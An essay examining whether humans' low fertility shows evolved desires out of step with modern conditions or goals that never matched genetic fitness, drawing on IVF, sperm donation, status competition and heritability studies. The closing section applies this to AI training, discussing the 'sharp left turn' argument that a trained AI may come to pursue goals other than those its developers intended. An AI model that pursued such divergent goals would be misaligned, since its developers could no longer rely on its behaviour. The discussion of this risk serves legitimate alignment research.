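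Couples who accept a donor still care about genes to some extent. In interviews reported in *‘Doing’ kinship*, most heterosexual parents of donor-conceived children considered genetics irrelevant to bonding with them. But most also thought that genes mattered for the child's likeness to the father, and wanted the same donor for all their children so that the children would be full siblings. Using one donor makes the family more like one in which both parents are genetic parents, but it doesn't spread the father's genes, since he isn't genetically related to any of the children.

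Adoption gives people a child to raise without pregnancy or a genetic link. It is much rarer than IVF, but the number of adoptions depends heavily on how many children are available. In England, only about 3,000 children a year leave care through adoption, and few of them are newborns. Would-be parents must also pass a long assessment, and private adoption, where it is legal, can cost as much as several cycles of IVF. The rarity of adoption therefore doesn't show that few infertile people would accept it.

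Kirkman-Brown and Martins report that around one in four patients stop fertility treatment, often because of the psychological burden or a loss of hope. A fitness maximiser who still had a realistic chance of having a child would continue despite the distress, though one with little money might have to stop.

### Children to raise, and not many of them

IVF patients are mostly people who put off having children, or had no chance to have them, until their fertility was falling. The average British patient starts treatment at 34.8. In Japan the average age of women in treatment is 37.3, and more than a third of cycles involve women aged 40 or over. Some patients had spent years looking for a partner or trying to conceive, while others had used contraception through their most fertile years. Chambers warns that some people delay because they wrongly believe that IVF can easily solve any problem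 later. Someone whose main aim was to have many descendants would have started much earlier.

IVF also rarely leads to a large family. Chambers says that it is very good at resolving childlessness but does little to raise the average number of children per woman. IVF patients' small families are weaker evidence about what they want than those of fertile couples, because age and money limit how many children IVF patients can have, and some local NHS boards refuse to fund IVF for people who already have a child. Still, couples with frozen embryos can try for another baby without a new egg collection, and few of them go on to have four or five children.

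IVF patients' behaviour fits a wish to raise one or two children, preferably genetically their own, much better than a wish to spread their genes as widely as possible. People with the second wish would donate any embryos left over when their family was complete. The average embryo transferred in Britain has a 30% chance of becoming a baby, so a couple who gave four spare embryos to other patients could expect about 1.2 more genetic children, or somewhat fewer if they had already used the best ones. Other people would carry and raise these children at their own expense. Yet only 1% of British IVF births, or about 210 babies a year, come from donated embryos or from a donated egg and donated sperm. Demand for such embryos may be limited, and some couples may never learn that they can donate them, but many people who have paid thousands of pounds for a genetic child would also not want a stranger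 to raise another.

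## Is the cause a changed environment or different goals?

People in rich countries mostly want sex, success and a child or two of their own, and these desires leave them with far fewer descendants than they could have. One explanation, mismatch, is that evolved desires and the cues that guide them served fitness well until conditions changed. The other, divergent goals, is that people never wanted fitness itself, so a well-informed person would keep the same goals even when they conflict with having descendants.

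Suppose two men walk to the same street. One wants to catch a train and is following an old map that shows the station there, but the station has since moved a mile away. The other wants a loaf from the bakery next to the old station. When a passer-by tells them where the station is now, the first man leaves for it and the second buys his bread.

"Mismatch" applies to both men's situations. People could want descendants but have outdated ideas about how to get them, like the man with the map. Or they could want things that used to come with descendants but no longer do, like the man who wanted bread. In the second case, mismatch and divergent goals are both at work.

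### The same desires in two settings

The table shows a hypothetical woman who wants sex, status and the care of children. She lives first in a small band of foragers, without contraception, where half of all children die, and then in a modern city, where nearly all survive.

| | Foraging band | Modern city |
|---|---|---|
| Births due to her desire for sex | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Births due to her desire for status | +0.5 | −0.6 |
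| Births due to her desire to care for children | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Total births | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Surviving children | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Surviving children of a fitness maximiser in her place | 2.6 | 7.0 |

In the band, sex leads to most of her births, and status brings food and helpers that make another baby possible. In the city, sex leads only to an occasional unplanned pregnancy, and she puts off having children to get ahead at work. She has most of her children there because she wants a child to look after.

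She wants the same things in both places. In the band she has 0.1 fewer surviving children than a fitness maximiser would, too small a gap for any anthropologist to detect. In the city she has 5.6 fewer. Moving her back to the band would remove nearly all of the city gap, and giving her the maximiser's goal would remove all of it. Her environment and her goals are therefore both causes of her low fertility. Her goals always differed from the maximiser's, but this barely affected her number of surviving children until her environment changed.

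This is also why studies of traditional societies can't show what people's goals are. *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) describes a study in which Monique Borgerhoff Mulder used a model of animal mating to predict when Kipsigis women in Kenya would marry a man who already had a wife. The model worked well, but women who simply wanted security and enough land for their children might have made the same choices as women who wanted as many descendants as possible.

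### How far behind are human desires?

Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown coined the term "adaptive-lag hypothesis" for the idea that modern people live in conditions very unlike those they are adapted to, and they argued against it. Every species lags a little behind its environment because selection responds only after conditions change, but they think the human lag is small.

The first of their three reasons is that people build surroundings that suit them. Clothes, fires and air conditioning keep the body at temperatures it can cope with, whatever the weather. Earthworms do something similar. They still have bodies suited to the water their ancestors lived in, because their tunnelling changes the soil so that they can draw in plenty of water.

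People also repair the damage they do. Crowded towns brought measles and typhoid, and later generations built sewers and treated their water. Where such repairs fail, genes can change faster than biologists once thought. Laland and Brown cite a review of 62 species in which selection of median strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans.

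Their main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly just when farming, cities and medicine appeared. That would be odd if these things had left people badly adapted.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks modern life is bad for survival but, like Tooby's remark about population growth since farming began, it doesn't show that people have as many children as they could. Laland and Brown also wrote that populations with low birth rates were roughly stable, whereas seriously maladaptive behaviour would make them shrink substantially. That was a fair description in 2006, but by the same standard South Korea now has a serious problem, since each generation is on course to be less than half the size of the last. Selection hasn't had time to respond either, because four or five generations of small families would shift a trait by at most a fifth of a standard deviation at the rate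 Laland and Brown cite.

Laland and Brown accept that the taste for sugar, salt and fat is a real case of lag. They treat it as an exception, but like low fertility, it arises in surroundings that people built to satisfy their desires. Such changes raise fitness only when what people want also helps them to reproduce. Sewers and vaccines satisfy a desire to stay alive, which also helps people to reproduce, while the contraceptive pill satisfies a desire for sex without pregnancy. A population of fitness maximisers might well have invented the sewer, but it would have had little use for the pill except to space births. So part of the changed environment is a product of goals that diverge from fitness.

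### Competition for rank

A hungry person can eat until they have had enough, but competition for rank has no natural stopping point, because one family can rise only if another falls.

Suppose every couple has $400,000 to spend on raising children, and a child's basic needs cost $100,000. Couples also spend an amount r on each child's standing, through tutors, the right address and the right clothes. The number of children they can afford is

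400,000 / (100,000 + r)

If nobody spends anything on rank, each couple can afford four children. If one couple then spends $100,000 per child on rank, they can afford only two, but those two get ahead. Once every couple does the same, they all have two children and nobody is ahead. If spending on rank rises to $300,000 per child, each couple has one child.

*Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) presents a fuller model, in which parents decide how much to invest in each child's health, strength and skills, and how much in its social status. In the model, conditions like those of the demographic transition raise both kinds of investment and lower fertility substantially, especially where inequality is high and competition is intense. In a press release from Emory University (2016), Paul Hooper points to the fierce competition for jobs in modern labour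 markets and the huge range of goods that people can use to signal success. According to the release, the model shows that the argument is biologically plausible. That claim is suitably modest, since a model can't show that real parents behave this way.

Some evidence goes against the claim about inequality. In rural Poland, Colleran and colleagues found lower fertility in communities where wealth was more equal. Perhaps neighbours with similar wealth compete hardest because a small gain is enough to overtake someone, but if so, inequality is a poor measure of competition. Colleran and colleagues also found no sign that the most educated women became wealthier by having fewer children. In Uppsala, the educational advantages of a small family did not lead to more grandchildren, so parents who invest heavily in rank don't seem to gain descendants by it.

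*When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings* (Yong, Lim and Li, 2023) argues that people are preoccupied with status because of a mismatch between evolved mechanisms and modern environments, which give those mechanisms inputs they were not designed for. According to the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams's summary of related work by Yong and colleagues, large cities, inequality and complex hierarchies intensify competition. A forager could compare herself with a few dozen other adults, while an office worker with a phone can compare herself with thousands, many of whom are doing better.

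Yong and colleagues think economic explanations can't account for the especially low fertility of East Asia, their main case. As The Hindu points out in a summary of their work, people today are much richer than their ancestors but have far fewer children. This is a good argument against absolute poverty as the cause, but a weaker one against cost, because what parents think a child needs has risen along with incomes, as the theory of status competition itself predicts. East Asian culture can't be the whole explanation either, since Thailand's total fertility rate is as low as Singapore's and Colombia's is not much higher.

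There is also some evidence about individuals. Lim, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes* that people with a stronger desire for status wanted fewer children, which in turn was associated with wanting to marry and have a first child later. The study measured attitudes rather than births. Ambitious people may also differ in education or in how much they like children. One of the researchers says in PsyPost's *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later* (2023) that future work will have to separate competition for status from related variables.

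### Fewer relatives to encourage births

Lesley Newson and colleagues put more weight on who people spend time with. When a woman has a baby, her mother, aunts and cousins gain a relative who carries some of their genes, but her coworkers do not. According to Colleran, the theory assumes that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else.

In a village where a woman talks mostly to relatives, even a weak bias towards encouraging childbearing can keep large families normal, with some help from natural selection. Schooling, migration and paid work then bring her into contact with many people outside her family. Even if none of them discourages her from having children, she hears a little less encouragement than her mother did and gives a little less to her own daughter, so the family size that people consider normal gradually falls.

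Gradual drift could explain why births keep falling long after clinics and schools have become common. It fits the fastest declines less well, because many recent fertility transitions took hardly more than one generation.

Colleran objects that relatives don't all want more babies. Researchers have found that relatives' effects on fertility vary a great deal, and relatives often have conflicting interests. A grandmother who would have to feed and look after the next child may well prefer that the child come later or not at all.

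### Copying successful people

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson begin with how people learn. A young hunter can improve by imitating the best hunter in the camp. He may not know whether the man succeeds because of his arrows or his lucky charm, so he copies both. This strategy works well on average, even though the charm is useless. In a modern town, many of the most admired people put off having children while they studied and competed for good jobs. Others who imitate them may become educated but also have small families.

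A habit that lowers fertility can spread in this way because people can influence many more children than they can have. Colleran mentions teachers as an example. Suppose a teacher has one child and teaches 25 new pupils a year for 30 years, or 750 in all. If one pupil in 50 adopts her outlook, she has passed it on to 15 people, compared with six for a farmer whose six children all share her values.

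Colleran reviews several mathematical models of this process. In one by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, a preference for small families can spread even where natural selection strongly favours large ones, if people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too closely to the old norm. In another, by Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues, groups with little education adopt the preference from better-educated neighbours earlier than they would have on their own. This matches the finding that a country's births tend to start falling after those of neighbours with similar languages. In earlier work in the same Polish communities, Colleran and colleagues found that once enough women in a community were educated, less educated women there also came to prefer small families.

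Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish, live in the United States but keep apart from the surrounding culture, and they often have large families. This supports the idea that people learn family size from those around them. But Newson's theory fits just as well, because the Amish also spend much of their time with relatives, and so does the theory of status competition, because they take little part in the competition for degrees and careers.

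The biggest gap in the models is that most of them assume successful people already have fewer children, without explaining why. Boyd and Richerson argue that top positions are scarce, so the people who reach them tend to have given up something else, such as a large family. Their theory therefore depends partly on competition for status.

Biologists also disagree about how long a custom that lowers fitness can last. Mace cites simulations in which such customs rarely become established, because selection acts on customs as well as genes. But a custom can spread in the short term without raising fitness, and two centuries is short by evolutionary standards.

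### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Colleran sorts theories by whether they explain how low fertility began, how it spread, or how it lasts. The table sorts the four accounts above in the same way. She classes low fertility as bad for an individual's fitness in all four.

| Account | What changed | What people still do | Phase it mainly explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lag | Contraception separated sex from births | Pursue sex and status | Beginning |
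| Status competition | Chances to gain wealth and rank became almost unlimited | Invest in their own or their children's rank | Beginning |
| Loss of kin influence | Relatives became a smaller share of people's contacts | Listen to the people around them | Beginning and spread |
| Copying prestigious people | Successful people had small families | Imitate success | Spread |

These accounts often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a couple move from a village to a city, find office jobs and have two children instead of five. They now live near a clinic, compete with their colleagues for promotion, see their relatives twice a year and have a boss with one child. Each account predicts that they would have a smaller family. Colleran adds that even clear evidence of copying would be ambiguous, because people might copy a successful couple's small family by accident or because they have worked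 out that it helps them get ahead.

None of the four accounts requires people to want fitness. In these accounts, people want sex, rank, the approval of those around them or a life like their boss's, all of which once tended to bring descendants. If any of them is right, most people are like the man who wanted bread. The clearest exception would be someone who copies successful people because he believes it will leave him more descendants. He would be like the man with the old map, and we could test this by correcting his belief and seeing whether his behavior changes.

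### Tests that could separate the explanations

The table compares how a misinformed fitness maximiser and a person with other goals should respond to four changes.

| Change | Misinformed fitness maximiser | Person with other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Learns that large families leave more descendants | Plans more children | Changes little |
| Thinks about death, but learns nothing new | Changes nothing | May want more children |
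| Moves near relatives who praise large families but don't help | Changes nothing | May want more children |
| Gets an easy chance to have descendants they will never meet | Accepts | Usually declines |

In the Burkina Faso trial of free contraception, the economists told some parents that only about half as many children died as the parents believed, but this did not change the parents' beliefs.

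If the correction had worked, it could have helped to separate the two explanations. Parents who want four surviving children need 4/0.8 = 5 births if a fifth of children die, but only 4/0.9, or about 4.4, if a tenth do, so learning that fewer children die should lead them to have fewer births. A fitness maximiser would have no such target. Better survival makes each birth more valuable to him, so he would have no reason to have fewer unless extra surviving children greatly harmed each other's prospects. Finnish mothers behaved like parents with a target as survival improved, though much else in Finland changed over the same 70 years.

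If couples in rich countries want as many descendants as possible but have few children because they wrongly believe that small families leave more descendants, correcting that belief should lead them to have more children. Researchers could tell randomly chosen couples that families with four children in Uppsala could expect about twice as many great-grandchildren as families with two, then count the couples' births over the next ten years. My guess is that the effect would be small at most, because parents who stop at two seldom say they did so to have more great-grandchildren.

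**Restoring a cue.** Mace wrote in 2014 that researchers had not done enough to find out how quickly people respond to changing cues. One experiment could ask half of a group to write about their own death and the other half about toothache, then ask everyone how many children they would like. People learn nothing new about how to leave descendants from either writing task, so a pure fitness maximiser should give the same answer after both.

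Such an experiment needs a lot of people. If desired family sizes have a standard deviation of one child, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.2 children at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people

With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than half a child. Even a large change in what people write down a few minutes later may not affect how many children they have.

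The effect of contact with relatives is harder to test. Researchers can't assign relatives at random, and couples who choose to live near their parents may have wanted more children anyway. Grandparents also look after children, which makes another child easier to raise, so a fitness maximiser would also have more children when living near them. To separate the effect of encouragement from that of practical help, researchers could study people whose relatives live too far away to babysit but phone every week.

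Even a clear positive result would not show that people want fitness. If regular contact with her aunts raised a woman's ideal from two children to three, she would still turn down a fourth. The result would show that her desire for children depends on her surroundings, as we would expect if mismatch and divergent goals both contribute to low fertility.

The best evidence that human goals diverge from genetic fitness comes from people who know what would spread their genes, could easily do it, and decline. They need to know very little biology, only that children inherit their parents' genes and that having four children therefore spreads more genes than having two.

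A cleaner test would compare evolutionary biologists with chemists of the same age, sex, rank and country. Both groups have the same long training and insecure early careers, but the biologists know far more about selection. If understanding fitness made people pursue it, the biologists should have noticeably larger families than the chemists, and more of the male biologists should donate sperm.

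Existing evidence is less clear but points the same way. The Australian men who disliked the idea of strangers raising their genetic children understood the genetic link, and it put them off donating sperm. Their answers show that some informed people decline to donate, but they can't be used to estimate how many would.

### Is it unfair to judge people by modern conditions?

A natural objection is that a creature can be well adapted and still fail in conditions it did not evolve in. A fish dies on a riverbank even though it is well adapted to breathing in water. Selection could not have prepared people for the pill, modern careers or sperm banks, so their behaviour around these things may seem to be weak evidence of how well selection shaped them.

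The objection is right about blame. Low fertility is no evidence that selection did a poor job in the past, and people have no duty to maximise their fitness. The objection also weakens some of the cases, because the people in them haven't clearly chosen to have fewer descendants. The Efe smokers had met a new drug that they found hard to resist. A woman who waits too long because she overestimates what IVF can do has misjudged a new technology. People who never find a partner in a large, anonymous city may want children as much as anyone did in a village.

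But the objection doesn't show that people want fitness, and new conditions are the best test of whether they do. A dog that follows its owner everywhere may love him or the sausage in his pocket, and we can only tell which by giving the sausage to a stranger. In the past, people who pursued sex, status and the care of their children usually left descendants too, so their behaviour could not show whether they wanted descendants or only those other things.

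The comparison with the fish also fails because the fish can't do anything about the riverbank, whereas people can understand a new situation and respond to it. In Laland and Brown's examples, people dealt with typhoid by building sewers and with infertility by inventing IVF, and neither solution existed when human desires evolved. People are often very good at solving new problems that keep them from getting what they want. For a healthy couple with money to spare, having more descendants is a much easier problem than typhoid or infertility, yet most such couples don't treat it as a problem to solve.

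So the objection doesn't apply when people understand the option and could take it with little sacrifice. Examples include the billionaire who stops at three children, the suitable man who knows about sperm donation but doesn't apply, and the couple who would rather discard their spare embryos than let another family raise them. The new conditions explain why these people have no specific craving for what they turn down, but not why someone who already wanted as many descendants as possible would turn it down.

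## Will natural selection raise fertility again?

People who want large families leave more descendants than people who turn down chances to have children. If children take after their parents in this respect, people who want many children will make up a growing share of each generation, and the average family will eventually grow again. On this argument, low fertility is a temporary result of a sudden change in the environment.

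In *What if fertility decline is not permanent*, Burger and DeLong (2016) call it "highly suspect" to assume that fertility decline is irreversible. They give three reasons fertility could rise: natural selection, the difficulty of keeping a large and diverse population to one norm, and the growing resource demands of modern economies.

Selection can raise fertility only if differences in fertility between people are partly inherited. Kelly, in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Population Growth*, adds that traits that raise fertility in one generation must also raise it in later ones. These traits can be genetic or cultural, as with a religious teaching. Consistency across generations is the hardest condition to meet, because the circumstances in which people decide how many children to have keep changing.

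### The breeder's equation

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that comes from genetic differences between people. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, limit the term to additive genetic effects, meaning those that sum across gene variants. If family size has a heritability of 0.2, genetic differences account for 20% of the variation in family size. The figure doesn't measure how much genes contribute to any one person's number of children.

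Animal breeders use heritability to predict how a trait will change:

R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability, S is the selection differential and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 10 kg more than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the lambs should grow up to weigh 3 kg more than the old average.

Family size is itself the number of offspring, so S is the variance in the number of children divided by the mean. In Kelly's example, one family has two children and another has six. The average family has four children, but the average child belongs to a family with five children, so S is one child.

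Now suppose that a population averages 1.6 children, with a variance of 1.5 and a heritability of 0.2. Then

S = 1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94

R = 0.2 × 0.94 ≈ 0.19

The next generation averages 1.79 children. If the variance and heritability stay the same, the two after that average 1.96 and 2.11, so fertility returns to replacement in three generations, or about 90 years.

The variance in this example may be too high. Among the 659 Swedish women Kelly studied, the mean was 2.08 children and the variance was 1.39, so S was only 0.67. The table shows how many generations it would take for fertility to rise from 1.6 to 2.1 children if S stayed constant.

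| Heritability | S = 0.94 | S = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Fertility starting at South Korea's rate of 0.8 children per woman would take seven generations to pass the replacement level of 2.1, assuming a heritability of 0.2 and a selection differential (S) of one child. By then, a generation would be about 4% of the size of today's.

### How heritable is family size?

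In 1930 Ronald Fisher estimated the heritability of fertility from the records of about 2,000 British aristocrats. A woman had about 0.2 more children for each extra child her mother had. Because a mother passes on only half her genes, Fisher doubled this to get a heritability of 0.4. Mills and Tropf object that parents and children tend to have similar education and wealth, which could make their family sizes similar even if genes had no effect.

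Twin studies try to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually grow up together. If the correlation in family size is 0.3 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins, the difference of 0.1 reflects about half the effect of genes, so heritability is estimated at twice that, or 0.2. This assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins'. Twin samples also exclude people who grew up without siblings.

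Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put most estimates of heritability in modern populations between 0.2 and 0.4. Researchers can also estimate heritability by testing whether unrelated people who share more genetic variants have more similar family sizes. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* did this for 4,865 British and Dutch women and found that common variants explained 10% of the variation in family size, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This method misses rare variants, so it should give a lower figure than twin studies.

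Collins and Page argue that a new environment can give old genetic differences new effects, which would explain why family size is heritable even though selection should long ago have removed genes for having few children. Before the demographic transition, a woman who adored babies and a woman who merely tolerated them might both have had seven. With contraception, the first might have four and the second none. Among Danish women, the heritability of family size was close to zero before the transition but reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

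Twins also live through the same decades, unlike parents and their children. The breeder's equation works only if the genes that raised the parents' fertility also raise their children's. If they do, then with a heritability of 0.2, each extra sibling should be associated with at least 0.1 more children. In Kelly's Swedish sample, the figure works out at about 0.05. In Uppsala, people from families of seven or more had no more children than people from families of one or two. Growing up in a large family may have drawbacks that hide some of the inherited effect, but these results suggest that selection is slower than twin studies imply.

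Some later evidence is more favourable to the argument. Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the group's children by the end of 1994. But the Danes were only about 26 then, so this may show mainly that those from large families started having children early. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* reports that the link between parents' and children's family sizes in France halved between people born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, although most studies of other countries found it steady or growing.

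### Forecasts of a recovery

Collins and Page put the breeder's equation into the United Nations' population model. In the original model, a country's fertility moves towards a long-term average once it has finished falling. They replaced this movement with selection at a heritability of 0.3.

| Projection for 2095–2100 | UN model | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
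| Total fertility rate, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Total fertility rate, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The forecast probably overstates the speed of selection. Collins and Page assume that family sizes vary as they would by luck alone, so the variance equals the mean and S is always one child. Fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation, however low it is. Real family sizes vary less than this because so many couples stop at two. With Kelly's Swedish figure for S, the rise would be 0.2.

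They also assume that nothing new will push fertility down, though they admit this may be wrong. A similar earlier forecast has already done badly. In 2013, Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries began a broad return to above-replacement levels, as First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* reports.

Most of the recoveries of that period did not last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) identified 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those have since dropped below 1.5 again. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. Much of the temporary rise occurred because the postponement of births slowed.

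Ciganda and colleagues also trained a neural network on the past fertility of 230 countries and territories. It was as accurate as the UN's model when tested on fifteen-year periods beginning in 1995, 2000 and 2006. It predicts that until 2038 fertility will tend to rise slightly where it is lowest and fall where it is above about 1.5.

None of this rules out a recovery through selection, which would take several generations. The network learns only from past fertility rates, so it could not predict an effect that has barely begun. But the record shows that selection is weak compared with everything else that changes fertility. In the worked example, selection adds about 0.006 births per woman each year, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility in the average country is falling by 0.062 a year, about ten times as fast.

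### Can culture stay ahead of selection?

*Fertility is going to go up*, by Collins, argues that selection can act on fertility even if policies and incentives drive it. People respond to incentives differently, he argues, and if some of that difference is genetic, selection will favour those who keep having children anyway. Whether this raises average fertility depends on how long the same incentives last.

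Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, model how culture can lower fertility and selection can then raise it again. In the model, people inherit a preference for a small or a large family, but they can adopt a small-family lifestyle only after seeing someone else live that way. At the start, 80% of people would prefer that lifestyle but have never seen it, so fertility is high. Once the lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The other 20% keep having large families, and because their children mostly share their preference, their descendants make up most of the population after some generations and fertility recovers.

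Colleran describes a second version of the model, in which low fertility can last. In this version, people have several preferences that affect family size, children can differ from their parents, and new lifestyles keep appearing. For example, selection might favor people who are indifferent to office careers. Their descendants might have large families until they discover a new pastime they like better than raising a fourth child, because indifference to careers would not make them indifferent to the pastime.

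Collins and Page think that people may become harder to distract from having children. Those who still have large families do so despite contraception, careers and wealth, so only something quite different would lower their fertility. This is plausible if they have large families because they love children, since that could protect them against many distractions at once, but less so if each group has avoided only one distraction. The models can't show which is true, but the speed of recent fertility declines suggests that such resistance is not yet common.

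### High-fertility religious groups

A religious group with large families could grow much faster than genetic selection would raise average fertility. In Larsmo, on the west coast of Finland, about 40% of inhabitants belonged to Laestadianism, a Lutheran revival movement that opposes contraception. Over 25 years, the Laestadians averaged about six children, while their neighbours averaged about two. Kelly imagines a similar group that makes up 1% of Sweden's population and averages 5.75 children, while everyone else averages 1.75. If its members marry only each other and none leave, the group makes up 79% of the population after five generations.

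In reality, some children raised in such groups leave. If each couple has n children and a share q of them stay, the group multiplies by nq/2 each generation, so it grows only if nq is more than two. The next table repeats Kelly's calculation with different leaving rates, assuming that those who leave have 1.75 children, like the rest of the population.

| Share of children who leave | Group's share after 3 generations | After 5 generations | Average family after 5 generations |
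|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 79% | 4.9 |
| 15% | 17% | 54% | 3.9 |
| One third | 9% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Two thirds | 1% | 1% | 1.8 |

Most estimates of the share of Amish who leave are around 15% or less. At that rate, a group with six children per couple multiplies by about 2.5 each generation. Less isolated groups have more trouble keeping their members. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, even though religious people had larger families.

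The table also assumes that the group's families stay large. American women born in the 1970s who regularly attended church had about 20% fewer children than churchgoers born in the 1940s, and the decline was much the same among other women. A group whose average fell to 2.3 children would shrink if more than 13% of those children left. A few strict groups with six children per family could still eventually raise a country's fertility if they stay separate while they grow from a tiny minority into a large part of the population.

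### What would selection favour?

Selection acts on whatever makes people have more children, which need not be a stronger desire for children. Collins and Page mention a liking for children, but also personality, the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility. A tendency to have children early or to be careless with contraception would also spread if it ran in families.

Physical fertility might even decline. In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) argue that low mortality and small families have weakened selection against harmful mutations, and that this is already reducing people's ability to conceive. They also think birth rates have been low for too short a time for selection to have adapted people to them. If they are right, later generations might want more children but need more medical help to have them.

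The best evidence that selection could strengthen the wish for children comes from an American study cited by Collins and Page. It estimated the heritability of desired, ideal and expected family sizes at between 0.24 and 0.76. Suppose selection does strengthen this wish, and by 2200 most couples want four children and have them. They would have more descendants than today's couples because they liked raising children more. They would still have no reason to donate their spare embryos to strangers, and a couple who felt that four was enough would stop there even if they could easily raise eight. The Laestadians' large families don't show a wish for fitness either, since their church's opposition to contraception is enough to explain them.

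Selection could in principle favour a wish for descendants as such. If a man became a sperm donor because he had this wish, and his many children inherited it, the wish would spread much faster than a fondness for babies. But selection can only spread a wish that some people already have and pass on, and few men try to become donors, which suggests that this wish is rare.

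## Does intelligence lead to pursuing what selection favoured?

People are the only creatures known to understand natural selection, yet hardly any of them try to leave as many descendants as possible. Several writers take this as evidence about intelligence in general. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In every generation of our ancestors, selection favoured traits that raised fitness.
2. Humans became intelligent enough to understand what raises fitness and to plan for it.
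3. When people know of cheap ways to raise their fitness, most decline them.
4. Therefore, intelligence alone does not make a creature pursue what selection favoured in its ancestors.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of fitness. Premise 2 requires very little knowledge of biology, and sperm donors with hundreds of children show how many an ordinary man could have by using it.

Only premise 3 needs evidence. The best evidence comes from informed people who pass up easy chances to reproduce, such as suitable men who don't donate sperm and couples who discard their spare embryos.

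Intelligence is very useful to someone who already wants heirs, but the argument is that intelligence alone doesn't make a person want them.

### What one species can establish

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent creature comes to pursue what selection favoured, but it can't show how often this happens. Eight billion people are not eight billion independent tests, because they share nearly all their genes and most of their evolutionary history. Suppose we count humanity as a single trial and begin by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that the next intelligent species would adopt the goal at

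(0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3

Before the trial it was 1/2. The human case should therefore change our expectations somewhat, but it leaves a great deal open.

There is no sign among people that greater intelligence leads to pursuing fitness. Swedish men with the highest intelligence scores had only 0.09 more children than their brothers with average scores. A far more capable mind might still pursue fitness, and nobody can test this yet, but it's unclear why more understanding would have that effect. Learning why a desire evolved doesn't give anyone a reason to replace it. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight suspects that a desire for status motivated the essay, and reports that understanding this changes the desire by "essentially zero".

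### Different goals or incoherent ones?

People who don't pursue fitness could still have coherent goals. A couple who use contraception until they can afford a house, then have two children and stop, are getting what they want. Couples who go through IVF also make long and difficult plans to have a child. By contrast, a man who paid for a vasectomy, then a reversal, then another vasectomy would have incoherent goals, at least if nothing else in his life had changed.

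Dynomight scores how strongly modern people still pursue seven evolved drives, where 10 means as strongly as in our evolutionary past. Status gets 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average is 8.2. The numbers are admittedly made up, but it is plausible that people still want most of what their ancestors wanted and are good at getting it.

A creature with incoherent goals would waste much of its intelligence, but one with coherent goals other than fitness can use all of it to pursue them. Some writers on AI worry about this second possibility.

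### From human evolution to AI

AI developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it by hand. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and score its output on some task. They shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeat this many times. This method, called gradient descent, produces a system that scores well, but developers can't tell from a high score what goal, if any, the system is pursuing.

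*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) quotes a 2022 passage in which Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this process with human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start eating and having sex to increase it, and they invented condoms. Soares fears that AI could take a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not.

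Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, repeat the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and keeps the same personality. They expect most parents would eventually welcome this, although a fitness maximiser would refuse it. This is only a prediction about an imaginary treatment, but the Belgian fertility patients' answers give it some support, since the patients rated passing on their genes well below experiencing a natural process. However, people who value what is natural might also be the slowest to accept such a treatment.

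To get from people to AI, the argument needs another premise:

5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant way: both reward behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

If this is true, an AI that developers train towards one aim may come to hold others. There is a real mathematical resemblance between the two processes. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In simplified form, the two rules are:

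change in a trait's average = heritable variance × slope of log fitness

change in a parameter = step size × slope of the score

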